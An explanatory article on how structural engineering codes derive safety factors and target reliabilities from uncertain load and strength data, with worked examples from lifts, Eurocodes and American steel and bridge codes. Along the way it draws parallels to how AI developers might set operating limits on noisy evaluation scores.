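# Calibrating conservative operating limits for AI systems from noisy risk indicators: what structural safety factors can and cannot teach

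## What does it mean to set a safe limit from an uncertain measurement?

A safe limit is a number that people choose in advance to separate conditions they will accept from conditions they will not, such as a speed on a road sign, a dose on a medicine label, or a maximum load on a bridge. They seldom know exactly where harm begins, so they leave a margin. Structural engineers have long had to decide how large that margin should be, and modern building codes set it largely by calculation. Code writers collect data on loads and the strength of materials, pick a target for the chance of failure, and work out fixed safety factors that keep the calculated chance below the target. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar problem. Their test results are imperfect guides to the harm a system might do, and they must decide beforehand which results would be bad enough to hold back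 a release. Whether the engineers' procedure could help them depends on what it requires, and a lift is a simple first example.

### The rated load of a lift

The plate inside a passenger lift gives a rated load in kilograms and usually a number of persons. Barney, in *Rated Load and Maximum Available Car Area*, gives the European rule that the number of persons is the load divided by 75 kg, rounded down. A lift rated at 1,275 kg therefore carries 17 people. The practice of assuming a standard passenger weight goes back to British and American codes of the 1930s, which used 150 lb (68 kg).

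The load is the demand on the structure, here the total weight of the 17 people who step in. Nobody weighs them, and the total differs from trip to trip. The resistance is the capacity of the ropes and brakes to bear that load. It is uncertain too, because no two lengths of wire rope break at exactly the same force. The limit state is the boundary between acceptable performance and failure. Engineers write it as a function, here resistance minus load, that turns negative when failure occurs. *Load and Resistance Factor Design*, Galambos's 1981 account of the American code for steel buildings, counts fatigue, deflection and vibration among the limit states, so failure need not mean collapse.

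The standard deviation measures how far values typically stray from their mean, and a quantile is the value that a stated share of cases stays below. Suppose that passengers average 75 kg, with a standard deviation of 15 kg (assumed for illustration). The total weight of 17 unrelated passengers then averages 1,275 kg. Its standard deviation is about 62 kg, much less than 17 times 15, because heavy and light passengers partly cancel out. The 95% quantile is about 1,377 kg, so the passengers' total weight exceeds that in only one full car in twenty.

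Half of all full cars, however, would weigh more than the plate allows. This matters less than it seems, because most of the safety margin comes from other parts of the lift. Barney points out that a modern lift will not start when its sensor detects an overload, and that the brakes and traction parts must withstand 125% of the rated load, or 1,594 kg, which is more than five standard deviations above the average full car. The ropes have an even larger margin. *Suspension and safety gear*, a code of practice for lifts, specifies a safety factor of at least 8, which means the ropes' breaking load must be at least eight times the total static weight hanging from them, including the car and the ropes themselves.

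A ratio of that kind is easy to check, but it does not give the chance of failure. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which resistance averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and load averages 20 with a standard deviation of 4. The margin between them averages 30 and has a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8, so the average margin is 2.8 standard deviations from failure. Engineers call this distance the reliability index, β. If the margin follows a normal distribution, the failure probability is Φ(−β), the share of the distribution more than β standard deviations below the mean. Here it is 0.0027, or 1 in 370. The average resistance is 2.5 times the average load. Doubling both standard deviations leaves that ratio unchanged but raises the failure probability to about 1 in 12.

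### Two ways for a limit to be wrong

A lift's sensor directly measures the load that the lift must carry safely. Often the risk can't be measured directly, so people use a risk indicator, which is a measurable quantity, such as a test score, that stands in for the risk. An operating limit is a preset value of the indicator beyond which a system may not be put into use, or may be used only with added safeguards. Because the indicator is imperfect, the limit can lead to two kinds of error. False clearance means judging a system to be within its limit when its true risk is beyond it. Needless restriction means holding back a system whose risk was acceptable.

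Factories that inspect their products have long dealt with both errors. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), describes a machine that makes 1,500-ohm resistors. A resistor is sound if its true value is within 0.2 ohms of that figure. The machine's output has a standard deviation of 0.12 ohms, so about one resistor in ten is faulty. The meter that checks the resistors also has an error, with a standard deviation of 0.04 ohms. The factory has to choose which readings to accept.

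| Accepted readings, in ohms either side of 1,500 | Faulty resistors accepted, per 1,000 made | Sound resistors rejected, per 1,000 made |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 31 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 37 |
| 0.18 | 10 | 69 |
| 0.14 | 2 | 174 |

The 0.18 row is OIML's worked example; the other rows apply the same formulas to other limits. Moving the limit to keep out more faulty resistors also rejects more sound ones, but a more precise instrument can reduce both errors. In another OIML example, with the limit unchanged, a fivefold gain in precision cut false acceptances from about 0.1% to 0.04% and false rejections from 1.5% to 0.07%.

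The best row depends on what each kind of error costs. If accepting a faulty resistor costs the same as scrapping a sound one, the loosest of the four limits is the cheapest. If it costs ten times as much, the 0.18 limit is the cheapest, and at a hundred times as much, the 0.14 limit is. The two errors also tend to hurt different people. OIML calls the chance of false acceptance the consumer's risk and the chance of false rejection the producer's risk, after the party that usually bears the loss, and it treats the choice between them as a matter of business or policy. Sometimes the margin belongs on the other side of the limit. OIML calculates that police using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% should ticket a driver in a 100 km/h zone only from a reading of about 107 km/h, if they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. This gives the driver the benefit of the doubt,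 but someone has to make that choice because data can't settle it.

Suppose an AI developer has a new model and a set of test scores, such as the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous biology. The developer wants to bound the chance that the model helps someone cause serious harm. It cannot measure that chance directly, so it uses the score as a risk indicator and fixes in advance an operating limit, the score at which it would add safeguards or stop. A limit set too low loses the developer revenue and deprives users of a useful tool, while one set too high can harm people who never used the system. Even choosing a number is hard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' safety policies, describes one policy that lists biology benchmarks to run but gives no level of accuracy that would cause concern. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*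 (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus and that its safety practices often do not match established risk management. No AI developer is on record as deriving its limits the way structural codes do, so applying that method to AI is for now a proposal or an illustration.

### Scatter, bias and missing knowledge

The resistor calculation depends on OIML's assumption that the inspectors have already corrected for every significant systematic effect they know of. Systematic error shifts every measurement in the same direction, so averaging doesn't reduce it the way it reduces random error, which varies from one measurement to the next.

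The assumed passenger weight of 75 kg shows the difference between random scatter and consistent error. Barney cites estimates of average adult weight that run from 50 kg in Bangladesh to 87 kg in Micronesia, with 82 kg for North America and 62 kg for the world. Seventeen average North Americans weigh 1,394 kg, which is 119 kg above the limit on the plate. With the standard deviation of 15 kg assumed earlier, the mean weight of 17 passengers has a random scatter of 3.6 kg. With 170 passengers, the scatter drops to 1.2 kg, but the 7 kg gap between 82 and 75 remains. A designer who looked only at the scatter would grow more confident in the wrong number. Similarly, repeating an AI test that consistently understates what a model can do does not correct the error.

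Engineers also distinguish variability (aleatory uncertainty) from lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). Li and colleagues attribute variability to the structure and its surroundings, and lack of knowledge to the analyst. Wind involves both, because gusts vary however long anyone records them, while the designer's gust statistics come from a limited record and improve as it lengthens. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, offer a practical test, which classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model.

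This distinction is different from the one between random and systematic error. An unnoticed bias is a lack of knowledge, and so is the uncertainty that remains after a few measurements with purely random errors. Either can make a calculated failure probability substantially wrong. In the example with resistance 50 and load 20, suppose the true average resistance is 45 because the test specimens were slightly better than the material on site. The failure probability is then about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 370, and nothing in the original calculation would reveal the error.

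### From one safety factor to several

For much of the twentieth century, designers accounted for uncertainty with a single number, the factor of safety. American highway bridges were designed for over fifty years so that the resistance was at least the factor of safety times the load, according to ASPIRE's *AASHTO LRFD* (2008). The code writers chose the factors subjectively. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, Bruce Ellingwood's history for NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of keeping the stress in a member below 60% of the stress at which the material yields, a factor of 5/3. Nobody knew what chance of failure this implied. A history of safety factors from IStructE, the British Institution of Structural Engineers, notes how odd it was to calculate stresses to a precision of 0.01% and then add a margin of 50% to 100%.

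Judgement of this kind served engineers fairly well. According to Ellingwood, it works as long as the technology is stable or changes slowly, so that the people who write the standards can learn from experience. That condition is much harder to meet in AI, where the next system may differ greatly from the one that provided the experience.

The single factor also had a fault that experience could not remove, because some loads are more uncertain than others and one number cannot suit them all. Galambos gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, for several loads on buildings. It is 0.10 for dead load, the weight of the structure itself, and 0.37 for the strongest wind in a fifty-year life. If both loads are normally distributed and a designer allows for 1.5 times the mean of each, the dead load allowance is five standard deviations above the mean,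 and the true weight would exceed it less than once in three million cases. The wind allowance is only 1.35 standard deviations above the mean, and roughly one building in eleven would meet a stronger wind during its life. Raising the wind allowance to five standard deviations above the mean takes a factor of 2.85. If the designer applied that factor to dead load as well, they would pay for a structure that could support nearly three times its expected weight.

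Codes had begun to vary the single safety factor before they replaced it. *Hungarian Experience in Structural Design Coding* (Szalai and Lenkei, 1992) reproduces the "uniform" factors of Soviet practice after 1938, which ran from about 1.6 to 2.4 depending on the mix of permanent and variable loads and on how the member would fail. In December 1950, Hungary introduced a national code that used partial factors, one for each source of uncertainty. Many leading engineers objected. At a meeting in Moscow in 1952, opponents of a similar Soviet code warned of confusion and economic damage. Its developer, A. A. Gvozdev, answered by pointing to two Hungarian students in the room, whose country had designed this way for two years without difficulty. The Soviet Union adopted its code in 1955.

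A partial factor works on one quantity at a time. The designer begins with a characteristic value, a conventional quantile such as the strength that 95% of specimens exceed, and uses the factor to turn it into a design value, the more severe figure that enters the safety check. American codes use the same idea with somewhat different starting values. In the version Galambos describes, a beam or column passes if

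1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load ≤ φ × nominal strength,

where live load is the weight of people and contents, and φ is 0.85 for beams and 0.75 for columns, because theory predicts the strength of beams more accurately.

Galambos recalls that around 1960 several codes had already split the safety factor into multiple factors, but code writers had chosen the values by intuition. Although a theory of structural probability existed, methods for deriving the factors from data came only over the next decade or so. Szalai and Lenkei, looking back on four decades of Hungarian practice, concluded that statistics could handle only some of the quantities that decide whether a structure is safe. They proposed that designers set a further factor by judgement to cover the rest, including errors in the structural model itself.

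## How does a structural code turn scattered data into safety factors?

Code writers begin with a single member, such as a beam, and calculate its chance of failure from the scatter in its load and strength. They then reverse the calculation to find how strong the member must be to meet a target chance of failure. Repeating this for every member of every building would be impractical, so they look for a few fixed factors that bring most designs close to the target.

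### From scatter to a chance of failure

The calculation starts from the limit state function, which codes write as g = R − E, with R for the resistance and E for the effect of the loads. If R and E are independent and normally distributed, with means μ and standard deviations σ, the reliability index is

β = (μR − μE) / √(σR² + σE²)

The earlier example, in which resistance averaged 50 and load 20, had a β of 2.79.

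A normal curve suits strengths poorly, because it allows them to be negative. Sørensen (2002), in *Optimal, reliability-based code calibration*, reports that engineers often use the lognormal distribution instead, in which the logarithm of the strength follows a normal curve and the strength itself always stays above zero. If both load and resistance are lognormal, failure occurs when ln(R/E) falls below zero. For moderate scatter, the index is then close to a formula that Galambos uses:

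β = ln(μR/μE) / √(VR² + VE²)

Here V is the coefficient of variation. In the example both coefficients are 0.20 and the ratio of the means is 2.5, so β rises to 3.24 and the failure probability falls from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1,700. The means and standard deviations are unchanged, but the two probabilities differ by a factor of more than four because the curves have different shapes far from the mean, where few test results fall. Engineers therefore use β mainly to compare designs under the same assumptions, and Galambos calls the reliability it expresses "notional".

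Galambos applied the formula to a steel beam that runs continuously over two spans. In 41 tests, such beams had carried on average 6% more than theory predicted, with a scatter of 7%. The steel's yield stress averaged 5% above the specified value, with a scatter of 10%, and the dimensions matched the handbook on average, with a scatter of 5%. Independent scatters combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 13% for the beam's strength. The total load had a scatter of 11%. One part of the American steel code then in force led to a heavy beam with a β of 5.6, while another part allowed a lighter beam with a β of 3.5.

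An arithmetic slip shows how sensitive the result is to the mean strength. Galambos put the mean strength at 17% above its nominal value, but multiplying the averages just given puts it only 11% above. Using 11% lowers the two indices to 5.3 and 3.2, and roughly triples the calculated chance of failure for the lighter beam.

### The nearest point of failure

Many limit states involve more than two variables, and their formulas are seldom as simple as R − E. Early methods replaced the formula with a straight-line approximation at the mean values, so a structure's apparent safety depended on how the engineer had written the formula. In the example, R − E gives a β of 2.8. R/E − 1 and ln(R/E) become negative in exactly the same cases, but their straight-line approximations give 2.1 and 3.2 respectively.

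In 1974 Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind proposed an index without this defect. They measured every variable in standard deviations from its mean. On a graph with these units, the average structure is at the origin, and the combinations of load and resistance that just cause failure form a line. The Hasofer–Lind index is the shortest distance from the origin to that line. Rewriting the formula doesn't move the line, so all three versions give 2.79.

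The design point is where the shortest path meets the failure line. In the example, it lies 2.59 standard deviations below the mean resistance and 1.03 above the mean load, where resistance and load both equal 24.1 units. In standardised units, the probability density of normal variables falls off equally in every direction from the origin, so the nearest point of failure is also the most likely one. If this structure fails, it is most likely because it was much weaker than average while the load was only somewhat high.

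The sensitivity factors, written α, describe how the total distance divides between the variables. For two normal variables their sizes are

αR = σR / √(σR² + σE²) and αE = σE / √(σR² + σE²)

The sensitivity factors, α, are 0.93 for resistance and 0.37 for load, though European codes put a minus sign before the load's factor. Multiplying each by β gives the design point's distance from the mean, which is 2.59 standard deviations for resistance and 1.03 for load. The squares of the factors always add up to 1. Here they are 0.86 and 0.14, so resistance accounts for 86% of the variance in the margin. A variable that hardly varies has an α near zero and needs almost no margin of its own.

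The first-order reliability method (FORM) extends the idea to variables of any distribution by replacing each value with the point on a standard normal curve that has the same cumulative probability. A computer then searches for the nearest point on the failure boundary, which may now be curved. Treating the boundary as flat there gives a failure probability of approximately Φ(−β). Each step of the search needs only one more evaluation of the limit state function than there are variables (Vrouwenvelder, 2014, *Reliability based structural design*). By contrast, a simulation that drew loads and strengths at random would need about a million trials to produce some 70 failures at a β of 3.8.

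The search sometimes fails to settle on an answer, which the engineer notices. It can also settle on a point that is nearer than its neighbours but not the nearest overall, or the boundary can curve so sharply that a flat approximation is inaccurate. Vrouwenvelder warns that these last two errors may go unnoticed.

### Dividing the margin in advance

A design office can't run such a search for every beam. The true sensitivity factors also depend on load and resistance together, but one committee usually writes the rules for loads and others write those for steel, concrete or timber. The design value method avoids both problems by fixing the sensitivity factors in advance.

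BSI's *EN 1990:2002* (2002), the British edition of the code that underlies the other European structural codes (the Eurocodes), sets them at 0.8 for resistance and −0.7 for load. The design resistance Rd and the design load effect Ed are then the values for which

P(R ≤ Rd) = Φ(−0.8β) and P(E > Ed) = Φ(−0.7β)

A member passes if its design load effect, Ed, is less than its design resistance, Rd. The code's usual target is a reliability index, β, of 3.8 over fifty years, a choice that needs its own justification. With that target, on the standard normal scale, the design resistance lies 3.04 standard deviations below the mean and the design load 2.66 above it. The actual strength falls below its design value in about 1 case in 850, and the load exceeds its design value in about 1 in 260. The member fails much less often, in about 1 case in 14,000, because very low strength and very high load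 rarely occur together.

The squares of 0.8 and 0.7 add up to 1.13 instead of 1, which gives a small safety margin when load and resistance vary by similar amounts. BSI permits these fixed values only if the standard deviation of the load effect is between 0.16 and 7.6 times that of the resistance. For two normal variables, algebra shows that a design that just passes reaches the target when this ratio is between about 0.4 and 1.8, and never exceeds the target by more than 6%. The design falls short towards the ends of the permitted range. With a target index of 3.8, the true index is about 3.4 at a ratio of 0.16 and 3.0 at 7.6. Outside the range, the code assigns 1.0 to the variable with the larger standard deviation and 0.4 to the other.

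Two loads that vary over time, such as wind and snow, rarely peak together, so the code applies the full −0.7 only to the leading load and multiplies it by 0.4 for accompanying loads. At a β of 3.8, an accompanying load has about a 1 in 7 chance of exceeding its design value.

The partial factor, γ, for a strength is the characteristic value divided by the design value. For a load, it is the design value divided by the characteristic value, so both factors are normally above 1. The factor therefore depends on the choice of characteristic value as well as on the scatter. If a committee adopts a lower characteristic strength, the factor shrinks even though the member's actual strength hasn't changed.

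### A worked example at β = 3.8

Sørensen gives 15% as a typical scatter for the strength of concrete in compression. If the strength is lognormal, the formula in BSI's code puts the design value at exp(−0.8 × 3.8 × 0.15) times the mean, or 0.63. The characteristic value is the 5% quantile. The logarithm of the strength is normal, so it has a 5% chance of lying more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean, which puts the characteristic value at about exp(−1.645 × 0.15), or 0.78, times the mean strength. Dividing 0.78 by 0.63 gives a partial factor of 1.23.

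For a permanent load, engineers commonly use a normal distribution and take the mean as the characteristic value. With a scatter of 10%, the design value is 1 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 0.10, or 1.27, times the mean, which makes the partial factor 1.27. This factor covers only variation in the load itself. Calculations of the load's effect on the structure are never exact either, and engineers call the scatter and bias between prediction and reality model uncertainty. BSI suggests multiplying by 1.05 to 1.15 to allow for it on the load side. The lower figure raises the factor to 1.33, close to the 1.35 in the code.

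Snow and wind need a distribution for extremes, because what matters is the worst load in the life of the building. The Gumbel distribution is a common choice. It has a longer upper tail than the normal, and its design value is

Ed = u − (1/a) × ln(−ln Φ(0.7β)), where 1/a = 0.78σ and u = μ − 0.577/a

*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) uses a scatter of 20% for the heaviest snow load in fifty years. In units of the mean, 1/a is then 0.156 and u is 0.91, so the design value is 0.91 + 0.156 × 5.54, or 1.77. The characteristic value is the load with a 2% chance of being exceeded in any one year. If the yearly maxima are independent, it is almost equal to u, at 0.91. Dividing the design value by the characteristic value gives a partial factor of 1.95.

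The table gives these results with two more cases, before any allowance for model uncertainty. Design and characteristic values are multiples of the mean.

| Variable | Scatter | Distribution | Design value | Characteristic value | Partial factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel strength | 5% | Lognormal | 0.86 | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Concrete strength | 15% | Lognormal | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.23 |
| Permanent load | 10% | Normal | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.27 |
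| Wind, fifty-year maximum | 14% | Gumbel | 1.54 | 0.94 | 1.65 |
| Snow, fifty-year maximum | 20% | Gumbel | 1.77 | 0.91 | 1.95 |

The code's factor for all variable loads is 1.50, well below the calculated figures for wind and snow. Part of the gap comes from the shape of the distribution's tail. If snow followed a normal distribution with the same mean and scatter, its design value would be 1.53 and its factor about 1.69. BSI notes that the evaluations behind the target reliabilities treated variable loads as normally distributed for simplicity, and that extreme value distributions would have been more appropriate.

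Model uncertainty widens the gap further. Köhler and colleagues put it at 26% for both wind and snow, more than the scatter they assign to the fifty-year maximum of either load. Even with decades of weather station records of wind speed or snow depth on the ground, the engineer still has to estimate the resulting pressure on a particular wall or roof.

Model uncertainty also explains much of the code's factor for concrete, which is 1.5 instead of 1.23. Köhler and colleagues assume a scatter of 10% in the material's compressive strength and 14% in the formula that predicts how much load a compressed member can carry, which combine to 17%. They also assume that the real capacity is on average 3% below the prediction. With these figures, the design value is 0.57 of the mean material strength and the characteristic value is 0.84 of it. The factor is the ratio of the characteristic value to the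 design value, about 1.47.

The same calculation for steel beams gives a factor of about 0.9, and the code uses 1.0. The material and the formula each have a scatter of 5%, and real beams carry on average 15% more than the formula predicts. Steel's safety margin is already in the characteristic value. For structural steel, this is a nominal strength so low that, on Köhler and colleagues' assumptions, only about 1 piece in 10,000 falls below it, compared with 1 in 20 for concrete.

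Agreement between these calculations and the printed factors is weaker evidence than it looks. BSI states that most of the factors were based mainly on long experience of building, with statistical evaluation second. An analyst who knows that the answer should be 1.35 can usually find a reasonable scatter and allowance that produce it. An allowance of 1.15 for model uncertainty, also within the suggested range, would have given 1.46. The calculation also treats the means and scatters as known exactly, although a short series of tests leaves both uncertain.

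### Choosing a few factors for many designs

So far each variable has had its own factor. A practical code has to apply the same few factors to many kinds of structures, which makes some designs safer than others. For example, two members might both be made of the material with 15% scatter and a strength factor of 1.23, but one carries only a permanent load with 10% scatter and the other carries only snow with 20% scatter. If both only just pass the check with the code's load factors of 1.35 for the permanent load and 1.50 for snow, the lognormal formula without model uncertainty gives a β of about 4.2 for the first and 3.1 for the second. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 70,000 and 1 in 900.

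More factors would even out the differences but make the code harder to use. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020) describes this trade-off in general terms. Engineers calibrate partial factors to a whole domain of design situations, and the broader the domain, the less accurately a common rule fits each case.

Sørensen sets out the usual procedure. The code writers define the class of structures and the target, and they decide how many factors the code will have. They then choose a set of representative designs, with a statistical model for each, and give each design a weight (w) according to how common or important it is. For any trial set of factors, a computer sizes every member so that it just passes the check and then calculates its true index, βj. The best factors are those that minimise

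Σ wj (βj − βtarget)²

The code writers then verify the result. They also have to decide what counts as close to the target. The formula squares each design's distance from the target β, so it treats a design that is half a unit too safe the same as one that is half a unit short. At a target of 3.8, the design that falls short is about seven times as likely to fail as intended, and the other is about one-eighth as likely. The pair's average β is on target, but its average failure probability is more than three times the intended one. Sørensen mentions that code writers can compare probabilities instead of indices, penalise shortfalls more heavily, or set a minimum that every design must reach.

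### Two American calibrations

Galambos and others, for example, began research on load and resistance factor design (LRFD) for the American steel code in 1969. The hardest part was agreeing on the loads. In 1979 a group working at the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, set out to find load factors that would work for steel, concrete, timber and masonry.

The group first calculated β for members that satisfied the codes of the day. The results varied widely, but the most common values were about 3.0 for members under gravity loads alone and 2.5 for those also under wind. The group adopted these values as its targets, so the new code kept the average safety of the old ones. It then worked backwards from the targets to find the load factors, including 1.2 for dead load and 1.6 for live load. The committee for each material could then choose its own resistance factor, φ, to suit those load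 factors.

Galambos's figures for a simply supported steel beam let us check what the separate factors achieved. The table compares these factors with the earlier rule, which multiplied both loads by 1.7, and assumes the same nominal live load in each case.

| Live load divided by dead load | β with a single factor of 1.7 | β with 1.2 and 1.6, and φ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
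| 3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Under the single factor, the beam became less reliable as the live load, which was more uncertain, grew. The separate factors removed most of that trend, making the beam slightly safer where it had been least reliable and saving steel where it had been most reliable. Galambos stressed that judgement and experience played a crucial role throughout, and that the calculated reliability shouldn't be confused with the record of actual failures, which result from errors and omissions.

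The bridge code's writers instead fixed the load factors first, at about two standard deviations above the mean load, and then adjusted the resistance factors until the reliability index β came close to its target (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017, *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications*). In theory, both sets of factors should come from the design point, which for these loads lies less than two standard deviations from the mean.

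Better traffic data had also become available. The original calibration relied on a Canadian survey of fewer than 10,000 trucks, the only reliable data available at the time. Nowak and Iatsko used records of 34 million vehicles weighed by automatic scales at 37 sites in 18 states. They extrapolated from these records to estimate the heaviest load in 75 years, and calculated the design point for a range of concrete and steel girders.

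For bending in steel girders, the results compare as follows.

| Factor | Existing code | Calculated at the design point | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead load | 1.25 (1.50 for the road surface) | 1.03 to 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Live load | 1.75 | mostly 1.40 to 1.55 | 1.60 |
| Resistance, φ | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

Every recommended number differs from the old one, but the bridges would hardly change. For a girder with equal dead and live loads and no road surface, the old code requires a nominal strength of 1.25 + 1.75, or 3.00 times either load. The new factors require (1.20 + 1.60)/0.90, or 3.11 times, which is 4% more. The average reliability stays near 3.5. Sørensen explains that, in general, when there is one load factor and one resistance factor, the target determines only their combined effect. A reader can therefore tell little about how cautious a code is from a factor of 1.75 without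 knowing the other factors and characteristic values used with it.

The new data covered only traffic. Recent tests had shown that materials vary less than they did thirty years earlier, and Nowak and Iatsko estimated that the average girder is 5% to 10% stronger than the original calibration assumed. But they kept the old resistance figures because updating them would have required further analysis.

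### A better fit that Europe declined

Köhler and colleagues ran the most complete test of uniform factors, using the Eurocodes. They calculated β for 810 design cases, which combined nine materials and types of failure with various loads and ratios of permanent to variable load. They weighted the cases by how common they are, so concrete in bending counted for 40% of the total and aluminium for less than 2%. With the existing factors of 1.35 and 1.50, the average β was 3.74, almost on target, but individual designs ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. Under the model's assumptions, the weakest design is more than 2,000 times more likely to fail than the strongest.

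Köhler and colleagues then used a computer to choose the load factors. This lowered the factor for permanent load to 1.19 and raised the others to 1.60 for imposed load (people and contents), 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining spread was between materials, whose own factors they had not changed.

Other studies also find this spread but differ on the details. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* finds that the average β generally exceeds the target, but a non-negligible share of designs fall short. Meinen and Steenbergen, in *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design*, also recommend a lower factor for the self-weight of materials that vary little, but only slightly higher factors for wind and snow. The size of the correction evidently depends on the statistical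 assumptions, especially about model uncertainty, which is the hardest to measure.

The committee responsible for the second generation of the Eurocodes knew of the optimised factors but kept 1.35 and 1.50. In *EN 1990 'Eurocode'*, Formichi (2025), who chairs the committee, cites the reasons given in the official background report: the theoretical basis of the new factors is open to question, the track record of existing buildings shows no urgent need for change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. The report describes the old values as "a good and acceptable compromise".

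A code's track record is reasonable evidence that it is broadly safe enough, but it can hardly be used to distinguish a β of 3.5 from one of 3.7. Under the Eurocodes, countries can choose between three ways of combining loads, and Köhler and colleagues calculate that two of them lower the average β to about 3.5. That makes the calculated chance of failure about two and a half times as high, yet after some twenty years of use nobody has reported more failures where these rules apply. Failures are rare, and BSI notes that their actual frequency depends significantly on human error, which the partial factors don't cover.

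*A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) describes the discussion of target levels and load factors as still under way. Meanwhile, the second-generation Eurocodes are coming into use. According to BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural and geotechnical design* (2026), the United Kingdom will withdraw the first-generation codes on 30 March 2028.

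## How safe is safe enough, for a building and for an AI system?

Calibration brings designs close to a target reliability, but the target has to be chosen separately. Structural engineers have based theirs on the reliability of existing buildings, the cost of making buildings stronger, and what society will pay to save a life. AI developers would need a comparable target before they could calibrate anything, and they have much less to base it on.

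### Targets in three codes

The Eurocodes' *EN 1990* (2002) and *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), both set a target for each of three consequence classes. ASCE 7, the American load standard, has four classes, three of which appear below. The low class covers buildings that people seldom enter, such as barns. The ordinary class includes homes and offices, and the high class includes places such as theatres, where a collapse could kill many people. The number in brackets is how many buildings in 100,000 would fail during the period if the calculation were literally true.

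| Code and period | Low | Ordinary | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 1990, fifty years | 3.3 (48) | 3.8 (7) | 4.3 (0.9) |
| EN 1990, one year | 4.2 (1.3) | 4.7 (0.13) | 5.2 (0.01) |
| JCSS, one year, normal cost of safety | 3.7 (11) | 4.2 (1.3) | 4.4 (0.5) |
| ASCE 7, fifty years | 2.5 (620) | 3.0 (135) | 3.25 (58) |

A reliability index is hard to interpret without the period it covers. The European figures of 3.8 for fifty years and 4.7 for one year describe the same office building, because an annual failure probability of 0.13 in 100,000 adds up to about 7 in 100,000 over fifty years. This sum assumes that each year is independent of the others, which is reasonable for wind and snow. It is less reasonable for strength, since a weak beam stays weak, and a beam that has survived ten winters is probably not among the weakest. Meinen and Steenbergen recommend that European designers switch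 to the one-year period.

For an ordinary building, the American target allows about nineteen times as many failures over fifty years as the European one. The two codes use different statistical models, so this ratio doesn't show that American offices collapse nineteen times as often. The ASCE 7 figures in the table apply only to failures that come with some warning and stay local. For a sudden failure that would spread through the building, the target reliability index for an ordinary building rises from 3.0 to 4.0, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000 over fifty years. JCSS also recommends higher reliability for members that would collapse without warning.

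### Matching what already stands

*Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58* (1980), which derived the American load factors, based its reliability targets on existing practice. It shows how widely the reliability index β varied among structural members that just satisfied the 1979 codes.

| Member designed to the codes of 1979 | β over fifty years |
|---|---|
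| Brick wall in compression, inspected workmanship | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected workmanship | 4.7 |
| Concrete column with ties | 3.4 |
| Steel floor beam | 2.5 |
| Concrete beam in shear, minimum reinforcement | 2.0 |
| Steel beam under earthquake load, Los Angeles | 1.5 |

Taken literally, the failure probabilities run from 1 in 15 for the Los Angeles beam to 1 in 15 trillion for the inspected wall. But many beams and columns fell between 2.5 and 3.0 under the usual loads, and the group reported that the profession generally agreed such designs were satisfactory. It set targets of 3.0 for gravity loads, 2.5 for wind and 1.75 for earthquakes, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25 over fifty years.

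This procedure shows only that people have lived with whatever the real risk is, not that 1 in 740 is the right risk. Some of the differences between the indices were inherited, such as the lower index for wind, which came from an old rule that let designers use a third more stress when they included wind. The group asked whether the profession should justify that difference, accept that buildings were needlessly strong under gravity loads, or raise the wind loads, and it left the matter to a wider debate. The group also set the dead load factor at 1.2, although the calculations favoured about 1.1, because it doubted that engineers would accept the lower value.

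### Paying for safety

JCSS based its figures on cost-benefit analysis of simple example structures, and reports that they are compatible with calibration studies. A stronger building costs more to build and less, on average, in failures. If each extra unit of β adds c to the construction cost, and a failure costs H, the expected total is

C₀ + cβ + HΦ(−β)

where C₀ is the cost of the building without the extra strength. The total is lowest where a further small step in β would cost exactly as much as it saved. Suppose, for illustration, that c is 1% of the construction cost and H is five times the construction cost. The best β is then 3.25, a failure probability of about 1 in 1,800. If a failure cost ten times as much, the best β would be 3.9, or 1 in 21,000. If instead safety cost ten times as much, it would be 2.45, or 1 in 140.

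The acceptable probability is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the damage, and it rises as safety gets more expensive. JCSS's targets follow the same pattern. The one-year target for an office building is 4.2 at normal costs, 3.3 where safety is expensive and 4.4 where it is cheap. For the same reason, JCSS recommends lower targets for existing buildings, which are costly to strengthen, and for hazards such as earthquakes, where the scatter in load or strength can exceed 40%.

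Accepting lower reliability when an uncertain hazard makes high reliability too expensive is sensible for earthquakes but would be awkward for AI. It would mean that the less a developer knows about a danger, the more of it the developer may tolerate. The argument for lower reliability is weaker when the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, because the developer can pay for better tests instead of a wider margin.

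Minimising cost works best when the losses are mostly money. Where people may die, JCSS describes how analysts translate reliability into a cost per life saved and compare it with the figure for similar systems. Suppose a collapse would kill ten people, and raising β by half a unit costs $50,000. Going from 3.3 to 3.8 saves 0.0041 lives on average over fifty years, at about $12 million per life. Going from 3.8 to 4.3 saves only another 0.0006 lives, at about $78 million per life. If society is willing to spend $20 million per life on other hazards, a figure that has to come from outside the calculation, a code writer can defend stopping at 3.8.

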